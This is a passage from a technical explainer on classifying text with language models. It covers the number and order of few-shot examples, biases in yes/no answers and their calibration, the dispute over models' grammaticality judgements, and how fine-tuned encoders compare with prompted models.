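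| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

The gains for the first two models are small enough to be chance. The drops for the Llama models are too large for that, but their cause is unclear. One, two or three examples cannot show all four topics, so a model may have avoided the missing ones, as Liu's did. This could explain the drops only in part, because a model that used just two of the four labels could not score above 0.5, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.635 with two examples. Eight examples can cover every topic, yet Llama 4 Scout still did much worse with eight than with none. Dwivedi and Soni also listed the examples topic by topic in every prompt, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of their number and their order.

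Part of the original drop was a measurement error. The first version of the scoring program failed on replies that gave the topic inside an explanation, which made Llama 3.3 70B look far worse than it was. The table gives the corrected scores.

Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025) tested a wider range of example counts in *The Few-shot Dilemma*. They gave seven models up to 160 examples and asked whether a software requirement was functional, meaning it describes what the program should do. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B did best with roughly 5 to 20 examples and slowly got worse with more. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral-7B kept improving. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, declined from the start, and with more than 20 examples it answered "functional" every time or seemed to guess.

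For each new requirement, the program searched a pool of labelled requirements for the ones with the most similar wording. Even a five-shot prompt therefore drew on every label in the pool, so those prompts were not few-shot in the strict sense that Perez and colleagues proposed.

The best number of examples also depends on how many labels there are. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which used up to 128 examples to detect illicit online promotion, found that performance on yes/no tasks improved little after 16 to 32 examples, while tasks with several categories needed more. Min and colleagues had seen little gain beyond eight. They suggested that a model learns the format and the label set from very few examples, and that extra examples mainly help it learn the rule for assigning labels.

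### Hundreds of examples

Current context windows have room for hundreds or thousands of examples, which removes the ten-bit limit. A thousand yes/no labels could carry up to a thousand bits, though a model may not use that information.

*Refract ICL* (Akula, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) found that adding examples did not reliably improve results, even in models built for very long prompts, and that the choice of examples still mattered when there were thousands. The paper's method repeats the difficult examples and includes the model's own earlier guesses next to them, which shows the model where it was wrong. This improved Gemini 1.5 Pro's results, particularly on tasks with few labels.

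*MachineLearningLM* (2025) reports that ordinary language models struggle to learn from many examples on standard machine-learning tasks. The researchers continued a model's pretraining on millions of artificial prediction problems, each with up to 1,024 examples. The model's accuracy then rose steadily as the number of examples in the prompt increased from 8 to 1,024, and reached about the level of a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. So the poor use of long prompts seems to come from how particular models are trained, not from a limit of prompting itself.

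Some tasks require a long prompt. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) includes a test that labels 77 kinds of banking query with numbers instead of names. A model can learn what each number means only from the examples, so the prompt needs 77 of them to show every kind once. In most of the paper's other tests, the examples only show the model the format.

### Examples compared with step-by-step reasoning

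A model can also improve an answer by writing out its reasoning first. *TextReasoningBench* (Guo, Zhang and Qin, 2026) compared this with giving the model four examples. The table shows accuracy on the paper's three two-label tasks: irony in tweets, sarcasm in tweets, and positive or negative film reviews.

| Task and model | Direct answer, no examples | Direct answer, 4 examples | Reasoning, no examples | Reasoning, 4 examples |
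|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, Qwen3-8B | 49.1% | 61.7% | 66.5% | 78.2% |
| Irony, GPT-5.2 | 85.4% | 86.7% | 85.5% | 89.0% |
| Sarcasm, Qwen3-8B | 32.1% | 43.9% | 58.6% | 72.2% |
| Sarcasm, GPT-5.2 | 82.8% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Reviews, Qwen3-8B | 92.1% | 93.8% | 90.6% | 92.8% |
| Reviews, GPT-5.2 | 94.5% | 96.0% | 95.2% | 96.2% |

On irony and sarcasm, the small model gained more from reasoning than from examples, and using both gave nearly the sum of the two gains. Examples raised GPT-5.2's score by about one point when it answered directly and about three when it reasoned. On a task of sorting questions by type, however, each method alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score. It scored 80.2% when it answered directly without examples, 77.2% with four examples, and 78.9% with reasoning. With both, it scored 87.0%.

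The 32.1% on sarcasm is below the 50% that random guessing would average, which suggests that the model was strongly biased towards one answer. The examples and the reasoning may have helped partly by weakening that bias rather than by making the model better at recognising sarcasm. Distinguishing these two effects would require AUROC, which Guo and colleagues do not report.

Some studies find that examples harm models trained to reason at length. In *From Harm to Help* (2025), worked solutions lowered accuracy on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions in every model tested, and adding more solutions lowered it further. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) found that strong models usually did no better with eight worked examples than with none, and attributed any effect the examples had to the format of the answer. On the artificial puzzles of *Absurd World*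 (2026), examples lowered DeepSeek-R1-0528's score from perfect to between 0.88 and 0.98, depending on which rules applied. Qwen-2.5-72B, which is not a reasoning model, kept a near-perfect score.

A model may copy the length of the reasoning in its examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that examples with longer solutions generally gave better results on a mathematics test. For harder problems, the model's developers left the examples out because they can make the reasoning too short.

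This evidence concerns worked solutions to difficult problems. An example like "I sent the soup back because it was cold. Wrong: no" contains no reasoning to imitate, and GPT-5.2's gains suggest that short labelled examples can still help a strong reasoning model. For yes/no judgements, it is worth at least testing such a model without examples as well.

### Prompts with the model's own labels

Some questions are too hard for people to label reliably. One option is to use the model's own guesses as the labels in the prompt. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its research fellows, tested this on Llama 3.1 base models.

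Canavan and colleagues use a method they call bootstrapping, which starts with unlabelled cases. The model labels them, and some of these guesses become the examples in a new prompt. The model then relabels the cases using that prompt, and after several rounds the last set of labels goes into the final prompt. An earlier method, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), searches for labels that the model can predict from one another and that do not contradict each other. In its large-scale version, the model trains on most of its own labels, relabels the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Canavan and colleagues chose bootstrapping because earlier work had found that it was about as accurate and needed much less computation.

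The researchers compared three kinds of prompt, in which the examples had the model's own labels, random labels or true labels. All three show the same format, label set and kind of text. If the model's own labels work better than random ones, it must be because they follow some consistent rule. If true labels work better than the model's own, they must add information that the model did not supply, since its own labels are computed entirely from its weights and the texts.

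The consistent rule may not be the one the user asked for. Suppose a model labels ten political statements as true or false. Six of its labels match the facts, but eight fit the rule "left-wing statements are true". When these labels become the examples for the next round, the new labels will probably fit political leaning even more closely, and so will those in later rounds. The question is still about the facts in every round, but no step checks the labels against them. The labels will likely end up following the most salient rule, meaning the distinction that the model represents most strongly in those texts.

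In the arithmetic experiments, this effect grew with the salience of the misleading feature. The model had to say which of two solutions to a school problem was correct, and the researchers added a misleading feature to one of them at random. The methods included bootstrapping and several kinds of probe trained without labels for the task. When the prompt mentioned that a professor agreed with one of the answers, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

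For political facts, Canavan and colleagues used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, chosen so that truth and political leaning were uncorrelated. With prompts about whether a statement was left-wing, the labels from every method matched political leaning better than factual accuracy, as they should. With prompts about whether the statement was factually correct, the labels still matched political leaning better for every method, including bootstrapping, except one that combines many probes.

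Bootstrapping does not always go wrong in this way. On comments from a news site, most methods tended to pick out toxic comments even when the question was about sexually explicit ones, but bootstrapped prompts gave answers that fit the question better.

The last test mixed solutions to arithmetic problems with normative political claims, for example about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. These claims have no correct label, so a good method should give them middling scores and be confident only about the arithmetic. None of the methods that worked without true labels for the task did this. Some ranked correct solutions above wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.8, but they were about as confident about the political claims as about the arithmetic. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a summary of the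 same work, reports that bootstrapping eventually marked all the politically liberal answers as correct.

A user without trusted labels would have trouble noticing this, because the model's answers are consistent and confident whichever rule it follows. Checking those answers against even a few dozen reliable labels kept out of the prompt would reveal a rule this far off.

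## Biases in the yes/no answer and how to correct them

A model's log-odds for "yes" depend partly on the case it is judging and partly on things that have nothing to do with that case, such as which label came last in the examples. To a first approximation, the two parts add up:

answer log-odds = evidence from the case + bias

Subtracting a fixed amount corrects the bias only if the bias is the same for every case.

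### Label words, label counts, order and position

The choice of label words alone can bias the answer. A language model gives more probability to words that were common in its pretraining data, whatever the case being judged. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 sort texts into 14 equally frequent topics, and it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". GPT-3 tended to choose a topic more often if its name was more common on the web (correlation 0.67).

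Models also favour the label that appears more often in the examples. Text is often repetitive, so after eight lines ending in "Wrong: no" and two ending in "Wrong: yes", another "no" is a good guess whatever the new act is. With only one example, GPT-3 often repeated that example's label. The 2.7-billion-parameter version identified 36.0% of topics correctly with no examples and 25.9% with one.

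Labels near the end of the prompt have more influence than earlier ones. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same model three positive film reviews followed by a negative one, it classified nearly 90% of new reviews as negative. Reordering the same four reviews could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The diary prompt ends with a "no", so this bias would pull the model's answer towards no.

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021), Lu, Bartolo and colleagues tried all 24 orders of four example film reviews on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%. Good orders did not carry over between models. One that gave 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 gave 51.6% with the next size down, and the scores of the 24 orders in two sizes of GPT-3 had a rank correlation of only 0.05. A rule such as "end with a yes" therefore does not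 help. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that orders that work well everywhere are hard to find.

If a prompt lists the permitted answers, their order can also affect the verdict. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the two answers, all eight typed decision models changed some of their verdicts, while general models from 2026 changed hardly any. Across the study's tests of irrelevant cues, most of the verdicts that changed were ones the typed model had been unsure of. Models whose probabilities closely matched their accuracy were still susceptible to these changes.

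### Dividing out the answer to an empty input

Zhao and colleagues estimate the bias by putting a meaningless text such as "N/A" where the new case would go. This text gives no evidence for either answer, so any preference must come from the prompt or from pretraining. In their example, with one negative and one positive review in the prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive.

The correction divides each answer's probability by its probability on the empty input, then rescales the results to add up to one. If p is the normalised P(yes) for the real case and p₀ is the one for the empty input, then:

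corrected P(yes) = (p/p₀) / [p/p₀ + (1 − p)/(1 − p₀)]

The diary prompt gave a normalised P(yes) of 0.60. Suppose the same ten examples followed by "Act: N/A. Wrong:" give 0.70. Dividing each answer's probability by its N/A value gives 0.60/0.70 ≈ 0.857 for yes and 0.40/0.30 ≈ 1.333 for no. The corrected P(yes) is 0.857/(0.857 + 1.333) ≈ 0.39, so the answer changes to no. This happens because P(yes) was lower with the diary description than with N/A, even though it was above 0.5 in both cases.

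In log-odds, the division becomes a subtraction. The diary case has log-odds of 0.41 and the empty input has ln(0.70/0.30) ≈ 0.85. The difference of −0.44 corresponds to a probability of 0.39. The corrected answer is yes only when p is greater than p₀, so the method moves the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70. Zhao and colleagues apply one more function to the two quotients, which changes the final probabilities slightly but never affects which answer is more probable.

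The method is called contextual calibration, by analogy with zeroing a weighing scale. In statistics, calibration usually means instead that a model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% sure.

The table shows some of their results, as percentages of correct answers. The entailment task asks whether one sentence follows from another.

| Task and size of GPT-3 | Examples | Uncorrected | Corrected |
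|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 175 billion | 0 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| Film reviews, 2.7 billion | 8 | 54.0 | 82.0 |
| Film reviews, 175 billion | 8 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| Entailment, 2.7 billion | 8 | 49.2 | 54.8 |
| Entailment, 175 billion | 8 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

The gains from correction are large where the model was heavily biased towards some labels. On film reviews, the largest model had almost no bias to correct.

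### When the correction fails

The empty input may not be neutral. With one example, GPT-3 classified 66.5% of film reviews correctly without correction. Using "N/A" as the empty input raised this to 74.2%, "the" to 69.1%, and "the man." to 79.4%. Zhao and colleagues averaged over three inputs, which gave 79.0%. Moral judgements pose a more basic problem, because an empty act is not clearly wrong. "No" is therefore a reasonable answer to it, and dividing out that answer would push every real act towards "yes".

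The correction lowers accuracy on some tasks. *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models* (2022) tested it on BLOOM, an open model, with eight examples. Average accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.4%. Accuracy on one task rose from 48.9% to 73.9%, but on another it fell from 78.6% to 75.8%. The paper's own method, which fits the boundary between the labels instead of taking it from an empty input, averaged 80.2%.

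Correction does not remove all the effects of example order. Lu and colleagues found that most bad orders made the model give one answer much more often than the other, as a misplaced threshold would. Correcting for this raised accuracy considerably, but accuracy still varied widely between orders. Either the empty input gave a poor estimate of the bias, or some orders also made the model worse at telling yes cases from no cases.

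No shift can repair that second fault, because subtracting the same number from every case's log-odds leaves the cases in the same order. AUROC depends only on that order, so it cannot change, although accuracy can if some cases move from one side of zero to the other.

In the earlier example of the eight acts, the wrong ones had log-odds from 2.4 to 3.1 and the harmless ones from 0.7 to 1.9. Subtracting the log-odds for an empty input would make every answer correct if that value were 2.1. If it were 0.5, all eight acts would stay above zero and accuracy would not improve. If it were 3.0, only the highest-scoring act would still get a yes, and accuracy would be 62.5%, although AUROC is 1 in all three cases.

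By contrast, the smaller model's entailment scores seem to have barely distinguished "yes" cases from "no" cases, leaving little for a correction to improve. Its corrected accuracy was 54.8%, barely better than the 52.7% that Lu and colleagues report for always giving the more common answer on this task.

If every case has the same prompt, correcting the bias doesn't change the ranking of the cases. When a program picks different examples for each case, as in the study of software requirements, each prompt has its own bias. Correcting these biases separately can change the ranking, possibly for the better.

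### Fitting a threshold on labelled cases

The alternative is to label some cases and choose the threshold that separates them best. For one film-review prompt, Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 was 94% accurate at a P(positive) threshold of 0.68 but produced many false positives at the usual 0.50. A fitted threshold corrects for any constant bias, including a difference in strictness between the model and the labellers, which an empty input cannot reveal. If the labellers marked only clear wrongs and the model also flags minor ones, a higher threshold will bring its answers closer to theirs.

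Setting the threshold takes few labels. Suppose the scores of positive and negative cases follow two bell curves of equal width, with means two standard deviations apart (d′ = 2), so that the best possible accuracy is about 84%. An experimenter labels ten cases of each kind and puts the threshold halfway between their average scores. The typical error in the threshold's position lowers accuracy by less than one percentage point. Under Perez and colleagues' rule, these twenty labels still count toward the number of labelled examples the method uses.

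Correction with an empty input sometimes does nearly as well as the best adjustment found using validation labels, as Zhao and colleagues reported for news topics.

A user can also correct bias with unlabelled texts. If the user knows that about 30% of cases are positive, they can set the threshold so that 30% of the texts get a yes. Lu and colleagues used a similar idea to choose the order of the examples in the prompt. They had the model write its own test texts, discarded the labels it gave them, and preferred orders that spread the model's answers evenly over the labels. This gave an average relative improvement of 13% across eleven tasks. An even spread is a sensible target only when the labels are about equally common, so the method would be a poor choice for a rare category.

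A bias can also raise a model's accuracy score. In the *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, many models were biased towards "yes" or "maybe" on a translated set of biomedical questions. This helped their scores because most of the correct answers were "yes". Newer models were less biased and scored lower as a result.

### What a preference for "no" consists of

People answering surveys tend to agree with whatever they are asked. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested language models for the same tendency and instead found a bias towards "no", whether "no" meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, changing the answer options from a neutral A and B to yes and no increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

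A model might favour "no" because of the word itself, its position among the options, or a tendency to reject what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separated these possible causes with 1.35 million trials on ten recent models. The models read moral dilemmas and said whether they approved of a course of action or, in a separate conversation, whether they opposed it. Huang took the rate at which a model endorsed the action when that required a "yes" and subtracted the rate when it required a "no". The result is 0 for a consistent model, −1 for one that always says no and +1 for one that always says yes.

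Claude Sonnet 4.5, without reasoning, scored −0.91 when the prompt printed "yes" before "no". Its implied score with the order reversed was −0.49. The average of the two, −0.70, is the pull towards the word "no" itself. The remaining −0.21 in the first score is a pull towards whichever option came last. The direction of this position effect varied between models, and sometimes within one model when the labels changed.

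Huang then replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B. Sonnet 4.5 then showed almost no preference for either verdict, so its bias had little to do with a reluctance to approve of things. GPT-5.6-Luna's yes/no answers were nearly balanced, at −0.08, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. In yes/no questions, a bias against the word "yes" may have been cancelling a bias towards agreeing. A user who only asked the question both ways would have concluded that this model was almost unbiased.

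The bias was largest on dilemmas where the model's probability of "yes" was close to 0.5, and it disappeared where that probability was close to 0 or 1. A constant shift in log-odds would produce this pattern. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.73, but raises one of 0.99 only to 0.996. A large bias can therefore go undetected in a test made up of easy cases.

Reasoning before answering moved Sonnet 4.5's score 0.70 closer to zero. It did not change Luna's yes/no score, although Luna's hidden bias towards agreement fell to +0.22. Huang concludes that no fixed adjustment can correct scores from a single form of question, because the mixture of biases differs so much between models.

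### Negative questions in six languages

*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. The models judged up to 105 short moral stories. The researchers asked each question in two opposite wordings, for example whether an act was wrong and whether it was right.

Asking both "Was it wrong?" and "Was it right?" separates a model's judgement from its bias towards "yes" or "no". The judgement is the average of the share of "yes" replies to the first question and the share of "no" replies to the second. The bias is half the difference between those shares, the first minus the second. With plain questions, it favoured "no" for every model in every language and averaged −0.11. A model with that bias and a judgement of 0.60 would say "yes" to "Was it wrong?" 49% of the time and "no"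 to "Was it right?" 71% of the time, so its majority verdict would depend on which question was asked.

In another condition, the models chose between two lettered statements, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did". They were slightly biased toward the statement listed second, by 0.05 on average, and toward the one that repeated the term used in the question, by 0.08. Reversing the order of the statements cancels only the bias toward the second position.

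Negative questions cause a different problem, because "yes" and "no" can each be read two ways. Someone who disagrees may answer "Do you not agree with what Finn did?" with "No, I don't" or "Yes, that's right, I don't". Linguists usually describe English speakers as using "yes" to affirm the term in the question, here "agree", and Japanese speakers as using it to confirm the whole negative statement, though speakers of both languages vary.

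The researchers asked for replies that began with yes or no and continued as a sentence, then interpreted each reply in two ways. A fixed rule counted "yes" as affirming the named term, and a separate language model judged what the full sentence asserted. The two interpretations differed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. When other judge models checked the conflicting replies, their judgements matched the first judge's in 93 to 96% of those to negative questions but only about half of those to plain questions, so much of the 3.3% was probably due to errors by the first judge.

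The convention depended on the exact wording as well as the language. In reply to English questions, models used "yes" to affirm the named term 99% of the time when the question began "Don't you think", compared with 22% for "Do you not agree" and "Do you not oppose". For questions like "Wasn't it wrong?", the rate was 97% in English and 21% in Chinese. Models also differed from one another on the same Japanese question.

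The judgements hardly changed. The sentences after the yes or no ranked the stories much as freely written answers did, with a median correlation of 0.94. The yes or no itself had a correlation of only 0.67 with the sentences that followed. Correcting for a general preference for "no" would not help, because the same word means opposite judgements in different replies. Huang and colleagues recommend reading the sentence, or offering complete statements as options and balancing their order and the wording of the question.

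Letting the model answer in its own words also avoids the problem. In the earlier English study, Huang had models state their decisions freely and used two other models to classify the replies. The two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored, and they never disagreed about which side a reply had taken.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

Linguists and cognitive scientists have argued since 2023 over what a biased yes/no answer shows about a model's knowledge of grammar. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy* (2023), Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT whether English sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half of them ungrammatical, and asked about each one ten times.

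| Model | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT, February 2023 | 57.0% | 75% |

None of the models beat chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and they often changed their answers when asked again. Native speakers did much better on those sentences and were more consistent.

The models separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly, in addition to being biased towards "yes". The table implies that text-davinci-003 answered "yes" for about 95% of the grammatical sentences and 84% of the ungrammatical ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.64. On the usual assumptions behind d′, even the best threshold would raise its accuracy only to about 63%. For the other two models, d′ is below 0.5 and the limit is about 59%.

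Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* that asking a model whether a sentence is "grammatically correct" tests its knowledge of that term, and that a speaker can follow rules without being able to describe them. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two. The GPT-3 models assigned the grammatical sentence a higher probability nearly every time. The exception was sentences with clauses nested inside one another, on which people also scored below chance.

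In their reply, Hu and colleagues also questioned the labels. The original study had marked "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the human participants accepted it. The study had also asked people to press one of two keys, while the models answered freely. When Hu and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were then more accurate than the people when scored against the original labels, though the two GPT-3 models stayed near chance.

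Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), in *Reply to Hu et al*, objected that this replaced a judgement about one sentence with a comparison between two. They argued that if probability reflects grammaticality, some probability threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found was right 60% of the time for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, similar to the models' own answers. They also found that Hu and colleagues had mistakenly accepted the reply "I will be meeting with John and Karen C", when the models were supposed to reply "C" for correct. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024), a follow-up with later chatbots, still found lower accuracy on ungrammatical sentences, especially for Bard and ChatGPT-3.5.

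Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explained why a single probability threshold should fail. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message as well as on whether it breaks a rule. The ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" can be more probable than the grammatical "Cordelia went to the store herself" because sentences about Cordelia are rare. Comparing two sentences with the same message cancels out the message's effect on probability. In effect, this subtracts a different amount for each pair, so unlike a constant shift, it can improve a ranking.

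In their tests on English sentences, the models preferred the grammatical sentence in about 80% of pairs, but no probability-based score separated unpaired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences with an AUROC above 0.75. These figures are closer than the dispute might suggest, because AUROC is also the share of pairs ordered correctly when each pair combines a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence drawn at random.

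Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested whether bad grammar has its own effect on probability. They took sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending to "water cold", "cold tears" or "cold laptops". All eight models assigned lower probability to ungrammatical endings like "water cold" than to the originals. But compared with the ungrammatical endings, they assigned equal or lower probability to endings like "cold tears", and lower probability to endings like "cold laptops".

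This shows that a low probability is not a reliable sign of bad grammar. It is weaker evidence that models cannot tell bad grammar from nonsense, because "cold laptops" also changes the message, and Hu and colleagues' theory predicts a low probability for that too. Matched pairs are good evidence that a model has learned something about grammar, but they can't be used to judge a new sentence without a partner.

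## How a fine-tuned encoder learns a judgement, and how few-shot GPT-3 compared

A fine-tuned encoder doesn't use a prompt, so example order and label words can't bias its judgements. Training sets its threshold between yes and no along with the rest of its weights, but this takes thousands of labelled cases, compared with ten for a prompt. In 2020, encoders hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3 beat it by wide margins on word meanings and on most kinds of moral judgement.

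### From labelled text to adjusted weights

BERT puts a marker token at the start of every text, and the vector at that position after the last layer serves as a summary of the whole text. In BERT-large this vector, h, is a list of 1,024 numbers. Fine-tuning adds a linear layer on top, which multiplies h by a table of weights W and adds a constant b for each class:

s = Wh + b

This gives one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

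p(k) = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

With two classes, only the difference between the scores matters. It is the encoder's equivalent of the answer log-odds.

W starts out as random numbers, so the first probabilities mean nothing. Training then lowers the cross-entropy loss, which depends on how much probability the encoder gives to the correct labels:

L = −(1/N) Σ_i ln p_i(y_i)

N is the number of cases and y_i is the label that people gave to case i. If the labellers marked the diary act as wrong and the encoder gives "wrong" a probability of 0.45, that case adds −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80 to the sum. A probability of 0.97 would add only 0.03, and a probability of 0.03 would add 3.5, so confident mistakes add the most to the sum.

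After each small batch of cases, an algorithm called backpropagation works out how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and the program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. These adjustments reach all the layers of the encoder, so the vectors shift until those for wrong acts are separated from those for harmless ones. A probe, by contrast, learns only the linear layer. For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues used batches of 8 or 16 cases and went through the data two or four times. With batches of 16 and four passes through the 13,910 commonsense cases, the program adjusts the weights about 3,500 times.

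Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured how accuracy grows with the number of labels. They fine-tuned Laya, a typed decision model built on a 395-million-parameter encoder, to answer questions about messages, such as which department should handle a support ticket. For comparison, they trained a much simpler classifier based only on how often short sequences of words and letters occur.

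| Labelled messages | Laya | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4% | – |
| 143 | 74.3% | 52.6% |
| 564 | 79.8% | 71.3% |
| 1,413 | 84.8% | 81.8% |
| 2,818 | 86.9% | 85.9% |

Laya starts at 69.4% because its developers had already trained it to answer questions of this type. Its lead over the simple classifier is large with 143 labels and within the margin of error with 2,818, so pretraining helped most when labels were scarce. However, a language model wrote both the training and the test messages, which may be easier to classify by their wording than real ones.

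### What else the labels teach

Training on labels also teaches the encoder how common each class is. If 5% of cases are positive and the encoder has learned nothing about the texts, the loss is lowest when it gives every case a probability of 0.05. The constants in b alone can produce this by setting the log-odds to ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ −2.9. A ten-shot prompt with five examples of each label suggests a rate of 50% instead. The user can state the true rate in the prompt, but nothing makes the model's log-odds match it.

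The encoder also learns the labellers' conventions, including unwritten ones, and their consistent mistakes. When Khan and Misri replaced 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, Laya's accuracy fell by 3.4 percentage points. When the wrong label for each answer was always the same, plausible one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, but a larger drop for consistent errors makes sense, because random errors partly cancel out while the encoder can learn consistent ones as a rule.

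A model can lower its loss by using any feature that correlates with the labels, even one unrelated to the judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a baseline on ETHICS that averages a text's word vectors and ignores word order. It got 62.9% of the commonsense cases right, so word choice alone predicts some of the labels. Their fine-tuned BERT-base was also sensitive to details that should not matter. It gave a probability of 55% that advising "Lauren" to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool" was clearly wrong, but 46% when the name was "Ruth".

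Test cases from the same source usually contain the same shortcuts, so a high score on them does not show that the encoder learned the intended rule. ETHICS uses similarly worded pairs to try to limit this problem.

### How many labels a prompt is worth

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, measured how much the wording of a question contributes. They fine-tuned two versions of RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 355 million parameters. One had the usual linear layer. The other received each text inside a prompt that ended in a blank, and learned to fill the blank with a word such as "yes" or "no". They trained both versions on the same numbers of labels, from ten to the full dataset, in 1,892 runs altogether.

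The value of the prompt is the number of extra labels the linear-layer version needed to reach the same accuracy, averaged over the accuracies that both versions reached. In another test, random first names replaced "yes" and "no", so the answer words no longer had any meaning.

| Task | Labels a prompt is worth | With first names as answers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 3,506 | 3,355 |
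| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | 752 | 453 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 282 | −122 |
| CB: a small three-way task like MNLI | 90 | 12 |
| WiC: does a word mean the same in two sentences? | −424 | −70 |

On MNLI the prompt helped nearly as much without meaningful answer words, so most of the benefit there came from the rest of the prompt or from the fill-in-the-blank format. The answer words mattered more on RTE and CB. The 3,506 labels are less than 1% of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, and a prompt improves accuracy much less for a developer who trains on the whole set.

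Both versions of RoBERTa were trained, so these figures don't measure the value of a ten-shot prompt to a model whose weights stay fixed. Khan and Misri's experiment allows the same kind of comparison for a model before fine-tuning. Laya scored 69.4% at that stage, and the simple classifier would need roughly 500 labels to match it. The number of labels depends on the classifier as well as the task, because Laya itself passed that score with its first 143 labels.

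### Word meanings: the WiC task

Word-in-Context (WiC) was one of GPT-3's clearest failures. Each item has two sentences that share a word, and the model must decide whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "we sat on the bank of the river" and "the bank refused the loan". The meanings match in half the pairs, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3 scored 49.4% on the test set with 32 examples in the prompt. They tried several phrasings, and none worked well. Fine-tuned BERT-large scored 69.6%, and the best fine-tuned model at the time scored 76.1%. *Analysis and Evaluation of Language Models for Word Sense Disambiguation* (2020) also lists 69.6% for BERT-base, which is about a third the size of BERT-large, so a larger encoder didn't help here.

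A larger prompted model did only slightly better. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) describes a model with three times as many parameters as GPT-3. Its developers asked whether the word was "used in the same way" in the two sentences and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The model scored 48.6% with no examples, 51.3% with one and 58.5% with several. A fine-tuned model had by then reached 77.9%.

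The same paper lists two other scores from the GPT-3 work, 55.3% with several examples (on the development set) and 0% with no examples. A model that always gives the same answer gets 50% on this task, so the zero almost certainly comes from a fault in the format or in how the answers were read.

WiC was also the only task on which Le Scao and Rush found that a prompt hurt performance, even after training. The cause may be the question, which does not specify how different two uses must be to count as different meanings. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) give the example of "club", which refers to a social or sports club in one sentence and a decision-making body in another. The pair is labelled "True" in the dataset because both are organised groups, but a model that draws a finer distinction answers "False".

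Zhou and colleagues tested six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on two new sets of pairs. The first was built from dictionary examples, much like the original set, and requires fine distinctions between meanings. The second uses 20 words with clearly separate meanings. The table shows average accuracy.

| | Fine distinctions | Clear distinctions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 67.7% | 74.9% |
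| Reasoning first | 66.8% | 78.5% |
| Possible meanings listed | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Meanings listed, reasoning first | 71.4% | 84.9% |

On the fine distinctions, the best model scored 80.4% with a list of meanings and 75.2% without one. The lower score is close to what the best trained models had scored on the original WiC pairs.

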